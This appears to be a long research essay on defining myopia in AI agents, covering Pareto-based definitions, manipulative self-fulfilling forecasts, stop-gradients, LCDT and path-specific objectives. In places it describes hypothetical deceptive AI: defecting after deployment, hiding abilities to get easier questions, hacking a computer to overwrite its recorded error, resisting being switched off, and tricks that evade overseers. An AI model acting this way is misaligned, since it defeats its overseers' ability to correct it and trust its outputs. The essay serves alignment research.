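With infinitely many rewards, there may be no suitable weights. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step forever and may once move a reward from a later step to an earlier one, but declines. Declining is efficient because any move leaves some step with less. Randomising among moves can't help, because the expected gains and losses add up to zero. Fixed weights favour declining only if no reward counts for more than a later one. But weights that never fall are either all zero or have an infinite sum, and Demski wanted the sum to be finite. His claim therefore fails for this perfectly patient agent unless he drops the requirement of a finite sum.

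Even when the weights exist, the agent may not be trying to maximise the weighted sum. An agent that wants its lowest expected reward to be as high as possible will toss the fair coin between (1, 10) and (10, 1). Equal weights allow this choice but give no reason to prefer it, because (1, 10), (10, 1) and every mixture of the two have the same total. Another commenter on *Complete Class* made this point about bargaining, where a procedure can reach an efficient outcome without maximising any weighted sum, and Demski largely agreed. The weights can also change between environments, since the proof starts from what is attainable in a particular environment.

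### Whose gains count

Demski doesn't specify which quantities to compare. They could be the rewards themselves or, for each decision, the weighted sum of rewards that the decision is chosen to maximise. For absolute myopia the two are the same, because the sum for decision n gives weight only to reward n.

For other agents they can differ. Suppose the quasi-hyperbolic agent always presses the milder button (+1 now, −1.5 at the next step). Counting only rewards still to come, it values the result at −1.25 at its first decision, as before, and at −2.75 at every later decision. At every decision it would prefer a policy of never pressing, which is worth 0. But never pressing is not a Pareto improvement in the rewards, because the first reward would fall from 1 to 0.

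If there are finitely many rewards and all weights are non-negative, an efficient policy fits a single fixed list of reward weights, whichever quantities we use to judge efficiency. If we use the decisions' valuations, the proof gives each decision a non-negative weight. Multiplying each decision's list by that weight and adding the results gives a single list for the rewards.

Defining myopia by comparing valuations, however, adds little to the condition that the decisions don't bargain. Decisions that jointly took every available gain would be doing the bargaining that Demski had to forbid. Comparing rewards avoids this problem, and an observer can do it without knowing the agent's weights.

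### Paying to switch and paying to switch back

A naive hyperbolic agent may plan at time 0 to wait for a reward of 15 at time 11, but at time 10 prefer an immediate reward of 10. Such an agent can end up with less reward at some steps than it could have had, and no more at any other.

Suppose the agent holds a claim to the 10. At time 0, a trader offers to exchange it for a claim to the 15 for a fee of 0.1. The agent prefers the 15, so it pays. At time 10, the trader offers to reverse the exchange for another 0.1. The agent now prefers the 10, so it pays again.

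| | Time 0 | Time 10 | Time 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades twice | −0.1 | 9.9 | 0 |
| Never trades | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The trader has made 0.2 and given up nothing. Knowing the agent's weights, the trader could have charged up to the full difference in the prizes' value to the agent, which is about 0.34 for the first exchange and 2.5 for the second. The agent's preference reverses only once, so the trader can do this only once with each pair of prizes, but can repeat it with every new pair.

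A sophisticated agent would refuse the first exchange because it would foresee paying to reverse it. But it can still refuse a Pareto improvement if it makes two choices separately. At time 0, it must choose irrevocably between 10 at time 10 and 14 at time 11. At time 10, it will also choose between an immediate 10 and 15 at time 11. It chooses the 14 and later the immediate 10, so it gets 10 at time 10 and 14 at time 11. The opposite choices would have given it the same 10 at time 10 but 15 at time 11. The agent ends up with less even though it predicted its own behaviour correctly and no one cheated it.

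Neither choice is inefficient by itself, since each trades reward at one time for reward at another. A comment on the LessWrong post *a fungibility theorem* points out more generally that a decision procedure can be efficient in each choice without matching any fixed weights. Fixed weights follow only if the procedure is efficient over all the choices it expects to face. If the hyperbolic agent chooses only once between the 10 and the 15, either choice is Pareto efficient.

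Whether an agent counts as myopic therefore depends partly on what its environment offers. *Complete Class* similarly criticises arguments from exploitation for judging an agent's real decisions by hypothetical trades it may never face. The example of the 14 and the 15 is less open to this criticism because it needs no trader.

*Partial Agency* mentions that a patient agent can also "money-pump" one that discounts steeply. This needn't involve a Pareto loss. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.05 can borrow 1 now from a patient agent and repay 19 at the next step. It values the repayment at 0.95, so it borrows. If it does this at every step, it gets 1 at the first step and −18 at every later one. Refusing every loan would have left it better off at every later step but worse off at the first.

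### An agent that always presses the button is efficient

The loan has the same structure as the original button, which brings +1 now and −10 at the next step. An agent that always presses the button seems as short-sighted as an agent can be, yet it doesn't refuse any Pareto improvement. This conclusion follows from Demski's definitions, though he doesn't discuss the case.

Suppose the button is available for finitely many steps. Under fixed weights w, a press at step n adds wₙ − 10wₙ₊₁ to the weighted total, whatever the agent does at other steps. If each weight is less than a tenth of the one before, every press raises the total, so always pressing has the highest total of any policy. If the weights are also positive, always pressing is efficient. Weights of 1, 1/20, 1/400 and so on meet both conditions.

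This also follows without weights. Any other policy has a first step at which it doesn't press. Its reward at that step is 1 lower than if it had pressed, and no later reward can make up for this, because a Pareto improvement can't make any reward worse. The argument would be the same if the loss were a million instead of 10.

Every policy is efficient in this environment. If the weights fall exactly tenfold at each step, the weighted gain from a press equals its weighted loss, so every policy has a weighted total of 0. A Pareto improvement would raise this total because the weights are positive, so no policy is a Pareto improvement on another. The Pareto definition therefore can't distinguish between agents that always press, never press, or press at random.

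The same holds for absolute myopia generally, as long as there are no ties and each reward depends only on present and past actions. At the first step where another policy acts differently, the absolutely myopic agent takes the action with the highest immediate reward. The other policy therefore gets less reward at that step, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

The argument fails if a reward can depend on what the agent will do later, or on a forecast of what it will do. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, a policy of taking both boxes gets $1,000 and a policy of taking one gets $1,000,000. These are two possible values of the same reward at the same step, so taking both boxes is inefficient.

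Under the Pareto definition, whether an absolutely myopic agent counts as myopic also depends on how it breaks ties. If it breaks them at random, it will sometimes choose 1 now and 0 later over 1 now and 5 later, so it refuses a free gain and counts as myopic. If it breaks ties in favour of later rewards, it takes the gain and doesn't count. A designer worried about deception would want random tie-breaking, so only the safer of the two agents counts as myopic.

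Always pressing is an example of Demski's claim that an efficient agent's behaviour fits fixed weights. But he also thought that the Pareto definition fits well with his earlier one, and the two differ on absolute myopia, which counts as myopic by his test for dynamic inconsistency but not by the Pareto definition.

Some familiar procrastinators are also Pareto efficient. The naive agent that puts off its report until the fourth Saturday misses a film worth 13, when it could have written the report on the first Saturday and missed one worth only 3. Its choice is still efficient, because writing the report on the first Saturday would have made that Saturday worse. The Pareto definition treats a small gain at one time and a large loss at another as incomparable, but most people who call a choice short-sighted are making that comparison.

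### Broad, but negative

The definition's main advantage is that it can cover forms of myopia that no generalized objective expresses. For example, a myopic predictor may not choose the self-fulfilling prophecy that would be easiest to get right. It then gets less reward than it could at that very step, so reweighting the steps won't explain its behaviour. The definition also doesn't require a theory of how the agent reaches its decisions.

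Defining myopia as a refusal of available gains describes the agent only by what it fails to do, which Demski found unsatisfying. Unlike a generalized objective, a list of refused improvements doesn't give the agent anything to pursue at each step.

The definition says that a myopic agent refuses "certain" Pareto improvements, and we have to specify which ones, and why, to separate myopia from incompetence. A badly written program that ignores every third observation will miss Pareto improvements, as will a robot with a faulty arm, and neither need be short-sighted. If the agent refuses improvements whose benefits come only after the next step, we are again describing a horizon. An overseer who knows only that a system refuses some improvements also cannot predict which ones it will refuse next.

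Demski hasn't since settled on a definition. His *Myopia Mythology* (2025) still describes myopia as a cluster of things that people are trying to form into a research programme, rather than one well-defined thing.

### Gains the agent has yet to discover

A real agent also has to find out what gains are available. Suppose pulling a lever carries no penalty and brings a reward of 5 two steps later. An agent that has never tried the lever misses this reward at every step, but it would be odd to call this a refusal. Demski therefore thought the definition should depend on whether an agent *learns* to take Pareto improvements, and conjectured that no learning system can learn to take them all.

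One way to apply the Pareto standard directly to a learner is to compare its results across possible environments instead of across time steps. An agent with a prior, meaning a positive probability for each environment it might be in, can maximise its expected reward averaged over all of them. Hutter (2002) proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that no other policy does at least as well as this agent in every environment and better in one. Such a policy would have a higher average, and the agent already has the highest. This is the argument from positive weights again, with probabilities as the weights.

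Demski objected that this approach assumes the true environment is among those the agent considers, which isn't realistic. One could try to fix this by including every environment that a computer could simulate, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that every policy is then efficient, including one that always does the same thing.

To prove this, they take any policy and any rival that might improve on it, and find a history after which the two act differently. They then construct an environment that reproduces that history and from then on always gives a reward of 1 to an agent that acts as the original policy does and 0 to any other. The rival does worse in this environment, so it is not a Pareto improvement, and by this standard no learner refuses an available gain. Because the environment is quite simple, the result also holds for much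 smaller classes of environments.

A learner can also miss gains because of its prior rather than because it is short-sighted. Leike and Hutter describe a farsighted agent whose prior makes it almost certain that departing from a particular policy leads to a reward of 0 forever. As long as the policy yields reasonably high rewards, the agent never departs from it and so never discovers its mistake. If its task is to predict a sequence of bits and the policy gets only every third bit right, the agent does worse than random guessing. An agent that counts only the next reward does learn to predict the sequence, because the prospect of losing all later rewards doesn't affect its choices.

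## Agents that ignore some channels of influence

A newspaper uses an AI system to forecast whether a bank will suffer a run, in which customers all try to withdraw their money at once. Customers read the forecast, so a high forecast makes a run more likely. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use this example to study forecasts that affect what they forecast. If the system makes one forecast and gets one reward, it has no later rewards to ignore, but it could still ignore the effect of its forecast on the customers.

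### A forecast that changes the odds

Suppose that announcing a probability p makes the run happen with probability f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p. A forecast that stays correct once announced is a fixed point of f. The only one here is p = 0.5, where f(0.5) = 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The system's reward is its log score, which is ln p if the run happens and ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. The best possible score is 0. When forecasts can't affect events, this scoring rule is "strictly proper", meaning that a forecaster gets its highest expected score only by reporting what it really believes. Here the expected score for announcing p is

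f(p) ln p + (1 − f(p)) ln(1 − p).

The accurate forecast of 0.5 scores −0.69. Announcing 0.96 raises the chance of a run to 0.868 and scores about −0.46, which is roughly the highest score available.

An absolutely myopic agent therefore announces 0.96. This makes a run much more likely, but still overstates its probability by about nine percentage points. Announcing 0.04 would score just as well and cut the probability of a run to 0.132. The agent is indifferent between causing a run and preventing one because its score depends only on how predictable the outcome is.

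A stop-gradient agent takes the chance of a run as given and tries to match it. If the chance is 0.82, the agent announces 0.82, but the announcement changes the chance to 0.756. The forecast and the chance agree only at 0.5, so that is the only forecast the agent has no reason to change.

Weighting rewards differently over time cannot distinguish these two agents, because there is only one reward to weight. If its weight is positive, the best announcement is 0.96 or 0.04. If the weight is zero, all announcements are equally good. If it is negative, the best announcement is 0 or 1, which risks an infinitely bad score. No weight makes 0.5 the only best announcement.

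People often call a forecast like 0.96 a self-fulfilling prophecy. In the discussion of *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, one participant conceded that the ordinary meaning probably requires at least two fixed points, so that a different forecast could have come true instead. Oesterheld and colleagues' formula for the bank has three fixed points, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An accurate forecast of 0.1 or 0.9 scores −0.33, and one of 0.6 scores −0.67. Even a forecaster restricted to accurate forecasts would therefore have a reason to avoid 0.6, but no reason to prefer the forecast that saves the bank.

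Other scoring rules have the same problem as the log score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is some f whose only fixed point doesn't get the best score. If f is drawn at random in a reasonably smooth way, the best announcement is almost never a fixed point, unless it is at the edge of the range. The quadratic score, another common rule, does even worse in the example above. Its best announcements are 0 and 1, for which the real chances are 0.1 and 0.9.

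From the start, the theory of scoring rules assumed that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes this assumption from McCarthy (1956). For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues can make the error as small as they like if the forecast's influence is bounded, but they prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also constructs rules for yes-or-no events that discourage manipulation, in a model that includes audits.

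### Optimising through one argument

The forecaster's expected score is S(p, q), where p is the announced chance of a run and q is the actual chance. The announcement affects the score directly, through how well p matches q, and indirectly, by changing q to f(p).

At p = 0.6, for example, q is 0.58. If q stays fixed, the score changes at a rate of (q − p)/(p(1 − p)), or about −0.08, per unit increase in p, because the forecast is already slightly too high. Raising p also raises q, which changes the score at a rate of f′(p) ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.8 × ln 1.5, or about +0.32. An agent that counts both effects raises its forecast, since they total about +0.24, while a stop-gradient agent counts only the first and lowers its forecast.

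Programmers can make gradient-based training ignore a channel of influence by using a stop-gradient. In the machine-learning library TensorFlow, *tf.stop_gradient* passes a value on unchanged but treats it as a constant when gradients are calculated. Treutlein and Hudson point out in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* that no mathematical function does this, because a function that returns its input unchanged cannot have a slope of zero everywhere. A stop-gradient is therefore an instruction about how to search, and it doesn't by itself give the agent a quantity to maximise.

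The point where the search ends can be described as a Nash equilibrium of a game. In Treutlein and Hudson's "oracle game", one player, the forecaster, chooses p to maximise S(p, q), and the other chooses q to match f(p). The Nash equilibria are exactly the fixed points of f. Each player takes the other's choice as given, the same restriction *Partial Agency* found in Nash equilibrium generally. If the payoffs stay the same but the forecaster moves first and the other player adjusts, the forecaster will take that adjustment into account and choose 0.96.

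Repeatedly replacing the forecast with the chance it produces also leads to the fixed point, if the slope of f lies between −1 and 1. In the example the slope is 0.8, so each replacement removes a fifth of the remaining error. Starting from 0.9, the next forecasts are 0.82, 0.756 and 0.705, and they continue towards 0.5.

When there are several fixed points, the forecaster's starting point determines which one it reaches. In Oesterheld and colleagues' version of the bank, a forecaster that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Neither is trying to cause or prevent a run, but the bank's customers could still lose their savings because the forecaster happened to start at 0.65. Treutlein and Hudson consider this safer than letting the system choose the outcome it finds easiest to predict, though they think the safest forecasters would predict only things they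 can't influence.

One could also give an agent the explicit goal of minimizing the gap between p and f(p). In the example, it would announce 0.5, just like the stop-gradient agent. But it would choose that number by working out how customers will react to each possible announcement, so it would use the channel of influence that the stop-gradient is supposed to block.

### Later rewards as an ignored channel

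Tetraspace, a LessWrong user, proposed a formula that covers both ignored channels and ignored times. Let x be whatever the agent adjusts, and let y(x) be everything else that depends on x. The reward is R(x, y(x)). At each update, the agent chooses the small change in x that would most improve R if y stayed the same, even though y then changes with x.

For the bank forecast, x is the announcement and y is the chance of a run. For an agent that counts only the current episode, y is its performance in future episodes. For a player in a Nash equilibrium, y is how the other players respond to its strategy. (Tetraspace calls all of these "myopic" and reserves "stop-gradient" for a mirror image, in which the agent takes changes in y into account but y doesn't actually change. Most other writers use "stop-gradient" for an agent that ignores the change.)

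The formula also gives the reward an agent loses by ignoring y. Suppose the agent presses the original button with probability x. If it counts only the immediate reward, it raises x, and each increase of 0.01 lowers its total reward by 0.09.

This makes ignoring later rewards a special case of ignoring channels. In *Partial Agency*, Demski asked whether time preference could cover every case or whether the more structured idea of a stop-gradient was needed. The bank forecast shows that time preference is not enough, because an agent can ignore a channel without ignoring later rewards.

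Tetraspace also suggested that an agent might ignore a channel because it doesn't know the direction of that channel's influence. Suppose the forecaster thinks that f(p) is equally likely to be 0.1 + 0.8p, so that customers follow the forecast, or 0.9 − 0.8p, so that they do the opposite. Whatever it announces, it expects a run with probability 0.5, so it announces 0.5, just as a stop-gradient agent would. If it learned that customers follow the forecast, it would switch to 0.96 or 0.04, whereas a stop-gradient agent would still announce 0.5. An overseer would see the same forecast from both agents until one of them learned more about the customers.

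### Fitting beliefs to the world

Demski's "directionality" requires a forecaster to fit its forecast to the world without changing the world to fit the forecast. He mentions that the opposite applies to values, since an agent should change the world rather than its preferences when the two don't match.

A commenter on *Partial Agency* thought the distinction between means and ends explained this better. In the commenter's view, people want to minimise the difference between beliefs and reality only because accurate beliefs are useful for other things. Demski agreed that accuracy is a means to other ends, but thought one still had to explain what kind of process pursues it, since people design learning algorithms to predict their data and not to manipulate it.

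He had first treated directionality and myopia as the same phenomenon. Wei Dai objected that a system could be myopic and still change the world to fit its answers. A trained model might acquire the goal of lowering the number stored in a particular memory location, where the computer records its error on the current question. For a long time the best way to lower that number would be to answer well. But a capable enough model might output a string that exploits a flaw in the software reading its answers, take over the computer and overwrite the number, all to lower its recorded error on the current question.

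One reply was that training would favour simpler goals, because a goal about a memory location requires a detailed model of the computer. Wei Dai answered that such a goal would eventually outperform simpler ones if the training data were diverse enough. Another commenter described how a model might gradually acquire this goal. The model first aims at correct answers, then learns that they always equal a number stored in memory, and eventually aims at that number instead.

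After accepting Wei Dai's point, Demski thought that a system that fits its beliefs to the world must be myopic, but that a myopic system need not do so. The first claim makes sense for a forecaster whose answers can affect its later scores only by changing the world. If it ignores every effect of its answers on the world, it also ignores their effect on its later scores.

### Goals over outputs

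Hubinger also thought that absolute myopia was not enough to prevent deception, and he described what he thought was missing. He distinguished goals about the state of the world, about the agent's own experience, and about its output. An agent with a goal about the world too easily acquires reasons to control the world. One with a goal about its own experience might gather resources to run simulations of itself having that experience. He wanted the agent's goal to depend directly on its output, rather than on the output's consequences.

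Another commenter added that "output" must mean the output as the program formally defines it, not the physical memory cells that store it. A goal about memory cells is a goal about the world, so it would bring back Wei Dai's problem.

Demski thought Hubinger had nearly found a positive account of myopia, but he worried that any goal about the world could be restated as a goal about outputs.

The bank forecast is difficult for a different reason. What the forecaster should believe depends on what it announces, so the instruction "announce the probability you believe" is incomplete until someone specifies which belief it means, even though it seems to concern only the output. If it means the belief the forecaster will hold after announcing, any fixed point satisfies it, and Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example has three. Hubinger accepted that his predictor might make self-fulfilling prophecies,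 and wasn't very concerned as long as it didn't choose between them for some hidden purpose.

Xu and Hubinger develop the distinction in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*. They assume a sharp boundary between an agent and its environment, and list four things an agent might value:

- states of the environment, like an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible
- its own internal states, like one that only wants to be happy
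- its observations, like one that builds itself a perfect virtual reality
- its actions, like "twitch-bot", which only wants to twitch

These are all called *consequential* agents. A *structural* agent instead values the rule by which it turns internal states into actions. For example, a consequential agent that wants a human overseer's approval has a reason to persuade the overseer that it is conscious and deserves reward. A structural agent tries to implement the decision rule that the overseer would most approve of. The overseer would disapprove of a rule that is openly manipulative, but might strongly approve of one that only looks safe.

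Valuing actions doesn't make an agent myopic. A farsighted twitch-bot would want to keep twitching, so it would have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Xu and Hubinger give the same warning about a farsighted agent that maximises approval for its actions, and conclude that safe agents might also need to be myopic about time. What a goal is about and how far into the future it extends are therefore separate choices. Hubinger's proposal needs both a goal about outputs and a time horizon that ends with the current output.

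Structural agents also have a weakness of their own. To judge a decision rule, the agent has to know which questions it will face, but people ask harder questions of a system that answers well. The agent may therefore have a reason to hide its abilities to get easier questions. This influence works through what people expect of the agent, and no single answer has to cause it.

Xu and Hubinger show that a structural agent behaves identically to a myopic agent that values particular actions in particular internal states. The two differ only in how they reach decisions. More generally, they argue that it is usually impossible to tell from behaviour what an agent values, though simpler descriptions may be more plausible. For example, a thermostat could value its temperature reading, its internal state or switching on the heating when that reading is low. An overseer would therefore have to look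 inside a system to find out whether it has a goal over outputs.

### Treating other agents as unaffected

*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* (2021) restricts how the agent reasons and leaves its goal unchanged. An LCDT ("lonely causal decision theory") agent follows causal decision theory, tracing the effects of each option through its causal model of the world. Before it does this, it cuts the last link in every path from its decision to another agent's decision or to its own later ones. It assumes that other agents will act on a fixed expectation of what it will do, whatever it actually does.

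The post tests this on a repeated imitation game in which the agent gets a reward each round for matching a human's choice. In the last round, the human copies the agent if it got every earlier round wrong, and otherwise chooses at random. The reward for the last match is large enough that an ordinary causal decision theorist deliberately fails every earlier round. An LCDT agent believes its answers can't affect the human, so it gives the best imitation it can in every round.

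In another test, which is closer to deceptive alignment, the agent can cooperate or defect but can't tell whether it is in training or deployed. Defecting in training earns 1 and ends the game, while defecting after deployment earns 4. Cooperating leads to the next stage, and an agent that never defects gets nothing. With one stage of each kind, an agent that commits to a single probability of defecting does best at 5/8, which earns about 1.56 on average, compared with 1 for always defecting. The post gives a probability of one third, which is the answer to the standard version of this puzzle, with different payoffs. An LCDT agent ignores its effect on the overseer and always defects. The designers want this because the agent reveals itself in training.

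The restriction makes an LCDT agent useless for many tasks. It has no reason to ask a human to open a door, because it believes asking makes no difference. If its reward depends on a human's approval, it is indifferent between all its answers. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* therefore proposes using such agents to simulate other systems. The main example is HCH, an imaginary person who can consult copies of herself, each of whom can consult further copies.

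In the bank example, the agent's forecast depends on what it expects itself to announce. If it assumes that customers expect a forecast of 0.9, it thinks they will cause a run with probability 0.82, and it announces 0.82. The customers then react to the actual forecast, and the probability of a run becomes 0.756. The agent hasn't tried to influence anyone, but its forecast is still wrong. The forecast would have been right if the agent had expected to announce 0.5. If the agent revised its expectation after each forecast, it would follow the same path to 0.5 as the stop-gradient agent.

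All this assumes that the agent's model labels the customers as agents. If the model treats them as machinery, or if automatic trading programs cause the run, the agent cuts no links and announces 0.96. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that its guarantees depend on these labels. It suggests that a learned model might label agents by default, or might copy people's habit of seeing agents almost everywhere.

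Some critics said that LCDT wasn't myopia. An LCDT agent can still plan for distant results as long as the plan doesn't work by influencing agents. For example, it might start building a paperclip factory today, expecting its later self to continue the work. A defender suggested calling this "selective myopia" or "agent myopia", but one critic still found the word "myopia" misleading. LCDT is myopic if myopia means disregarding some consequences, but most people would expect myopia to prevent long-term plans, and LCDT doesn't.

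How far ahead the agent plans depends on what it assumes about its own later decisions. It has a reason to start the factory if it expects to keep deciding much as it does now, but not if it expects to do nothing from the next step onwards. The post leaves open where this expectation should come from. One commenter worried that expecting to do nothing would also prevent the agent from thinking a problem through in several steps, and that expecting to keep deciding as it does now would bring back long-term planning.

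A harder objection is that the agent's predictions can be incoherent. Suppose the agent considers burning a kite that a man is flying. It has to assume that this won't change what he does next, so it predicts that the kite will be gone and that he will probably still be steering it to the left. One defender replied that the model would still compute an answer, in which the man mimes flying a kite. Another accepted the incoherence because it arises only when the agent is choosing and doesn't affect what it learns. But the critic then pointed out that such an agent might delete itself to free up disk space, since it would assume that its later self will produce the same output whether or not it does.

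The same critic noted that an agent can control what someone's choice achieves without influencing the choice. If someone is about to press one of two buttons, an LCDT agent can swap the wires. The reply was that the agent would have no reason to hide the swap, so an overseer might catch it in training. The critic agreed that this helps, but expected that correcting the tricks overseers catch would leave the ones they miss.

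### Counting only some causal paths

A designer can also write the restriction into the objective. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, consider "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, which are easy to manipulate and hard to specify a good reward for. An agent has a reason to control a delicate variable if there is a causal path from its action, through that variable, to its reward. Farquhar and colleagues remove this reason by calculating the reward as if the delicate variable had followed the course it would take under some default action.

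In the main example, a robot is rewarded for reaching an ice-cream before it melts. The reward is 1 if it takes the long way and 10 if it takes the short way, but a man is blocking the short way. The robot can clear it by pushing him into the river, which brings no reward in itself. An ordinary reward-maximiser pushes him in and gets 10. A robot with a path-specific objective calculates its rewards as if he would stay on the path whatever it did. Pushing him then gains nothing, so it takes the long way. If he falls in by accident, this robot does take the short way, because it responds to his actual position and ignores only its own power to change it.

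A path-specific agent can be farsighted even though it ignores some channels of influence. A robot of this kind could plan a long journey and count every reward on the way. An absolutely myopic agent counts only its immediate reward, but it can use every channel that affects that reward.

In the bank-run forecast, the path-specific agent treats the chance of a run as delicate, with a default announcement of 0.9.

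| Agent | Announces | Real chance of a run | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolutely myopic | 0.96 | 0.87 | −0.46 |
| Stop-gradient, once settled | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| LCDT, customers labelled as agents, expects to announce 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.76 | −0.57 |
| LCDT, customers not labelled as agents | 0.96 | 0.87 | −0.46 |
| Path-specific | 0.82 | 0.76 | −0.57 |

The path-specific agent has no incentive to influence the customers, but its forecast is accurate only if its default is 0.5. Removing the incentive to manipulate therefore doesn't guarantee an honest forecast. The log score doesn't measure manipulation or honesty here, because the only accurate forecast gets the worst score.

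Of the three positive descriptions, this one is closest to an ordinary objective. It specifies a number for the agent to maximise, without requiring the agent to hold a false view of other people. But the designer must supply a causal model, decide what is delicate and choose the default. Farquhar and colleagues admit that when an action has effects over several steps, experiments alone can't reveal how much of the effect travels along each path. The designer needs further assumptions, which are easiest to justify in a simulation.

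Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated article recommender whose users grow more interested in whatever they see. They treated users' preferences as delicate and tried three ways of setting the default. Over 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But preferences still drifted, even when the recommendations were random. An agent that doesn't try to change people can still change them, so the method is safe only where such side effects are harmless. They call this condition stability, and think it would be hard to prove in any real case.

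### Whether a world-model is myopic

In *Myopia Mythology* (November 2025), Demski returned to the idea that accurate belief is a kind of myopia. He claims that a world-model is myopic because it answers each question as well as it can in isolation. Since even the most farsighted agent needs a world-model, he argues that farsighted agents depend on myopic parts.

Demski places all thinking beings on a spectrum from farsighted to short-sighted, and considers both ends good and the middle dangerous. The most farsighted beings cooperate so thoroughly that they merge. Less farsighted agents may cooperate for years and then betray their partners, and more short-sighted ones would burn the planet for a quick gain. Very short-sighted agents are like domestic animals, easy to control with rewards and punishments. The systems at the short-sighted end care only whether each step is valid. They wouldn't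 resist modification, because they don't care about the future, and Demski doubts that they should count as agents.

He concedes that purely epistemic reasoning belongs at this end only if nothing accidentally introduces agency, and the bank forecast shows why that condition matters. The absolutely myopic forecaster also answers each question in isolation, yet it announces 0.96. A world-model has no such opportunity if its answers can't affect what they describe. But an agent acts on its beliefs, including beliefs about its own future actions, so its world-model's answers will sometimes affect what they describe, as the newspaper forecaster's do.

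One reply suggested describing these systems by the world they act in instead of by what they ignore. For example, it is more natural to say that a chess program acts on an abstract board than that it acts on one physical board and disregards everything else. On this view, designers could build world-models that leave out whatever an agent should disregard, though they would still have to decide what to leave out, as they do with path-specific objectives.

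Another commenter wanted a more rigorous argument and doubted that delegating to myopic systems is always best. A bureaucracy, for example, may work better when its staff can make exceptions than when they apathetically follow the rules. The commenter also pointed out that a myopic system can have farsighted parts. Scientists plan their careers around money, power and status, but the incentives of science are meant to make their results reflect reality anyway.

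## Whether any behaviour can be rewritten as an objective

An agent that never presses a button that would reduce its later rewards might simply have the goal "do not press the button", with no concern for anything after the current step. *Open Problems with Myopia* uses this example to show that a myopic agent can behave like a farsighted one, and adds that some myopic utility function fits any sequence of actions. If so, finding such a function for an agent may tell us nothing about the agent.

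### A myopic goal for every agent

One such utility function assigns 1 at each step to the action the agent actually takes and 0 to every other action. An agent that maximises this utility one step at a time does exactly what the original agent does, whether the original plans carefully or malfunctions.

Demski's worry about goals over outputs involves a less trivial construction. Suppose a farsighted agent wants as much total reward as possible, and we score each action by the total reward the agent expects from taking it. A second agent, whose only goal is to output the action with the highest score, will behave the same way as the first. In the button example, pressing scores 1 − 10 = −9 and refraining scores 0, so the second agent refrains.

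Demski assumed that Hubinger meant to allow only goals simple enough to exclude this trick. But simplicity doesn't exclude it, because "output the action with the highest expected total reward" is hardly longer than "get the highest total reward". Hubinger replied that he had almost asked for a simple function of the output, but had decided that simplicity was the wrong measure. He wanted the value of an output not to depend on its consequences.

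*Open Problems with Myopia* describes a more worrying case, in which a model pursues the goal "do well in training" at every step. This model is myopic, but it behaves well only because it is being trained. The post calls this case unlikely, because the goal seems more complicated than most goals training could produce, and because training improves a model in small steps, which probably can't lead to this goal. Both reasons concern what training is likely to produce, so they don't affect the logical point that such a goal exists.

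### How the agent computes the value

Hubinger's condition concerns the mechanism inside the agent, so you can't tell whether an agent meets it from a list of its actions or a table of how much it values each action. The farsighted agent and its myopic double both value pressing at −9, and they differ only in where that number comes from.

Suppose one agent calculates the −9 each time by predicting the later loss, while a second has −9 stored in memory next to "press". Only the second meets Hubinger's condition. If the loss falls from 10 to 0.5, the first agent will score pressing at +0.5 and start to press, while the second will keep refraining until someone retrains it. So the mechanism affects behaviour only when circumstances change in a way that the stored number doesn't reflect.

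This makes the definition about mechanism, but it still picks out one of several goals that fit the agent's past actions equally well, and it implies how the agent will act in new situations. It doesn't guarantee that the actions are safe. A planner that cares about the long term could fill a table with deceptive answers to every question used in training, and an agent that looked up its answers in that table would be deceptive without ever considering a consequence.

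A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* argued that rewarding myopic behaviour would probably not be enough to make a model reason myopically, at least until researchers know more about which solutions training favours. Training would probably have to reward the myopic reasoning itself, so an overseer would need to know what that reasoning looks like inside a model.

### The planner and the reward

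Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes any biases and mistakes. They prove that every reward function fits every policy, given a suitable planner, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward function is.

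For any policy, they construct three pairs that fit it:

- a reward of zero for everything, with a planner that always produces this policy
- a reward of 1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for the others, with a planner that maximises the next reward
- a reward of −1 for each action the policy takes and 0 for the others, with a planner that *minimises* the next reward

The pair with the maximising planner is the universal myopic goal again.

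Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation of the behaviour doesn't rule out these contrived pairs, if simplicity means the length of the shortest program. For any pair that explains the behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer than a program for the pair. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three contrived pairs. These are therefore always about as short as the shortest explanation, because they can contain the real planner and the real goal as a subroutine. Simplicity is also no help in telling a person's goals from their exact opposites, since reversing both the reward function and the planner adds almost nothing to the program.

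Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify the strength of every human bias. For example, an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, can affect what people will pay, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their proofs assume a programming language in which the conversions between pairs are short.

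The same problem arises for two agents that press the button. One doesn't discount, but its planner searches only one step ahead, so it misses the −10. The other's planner searches to the end, but the agent gives later rewards a weight of zero. Both agents will press however large the later loss is, so an observer can't tell from a record of their presses which one is making a mistake.

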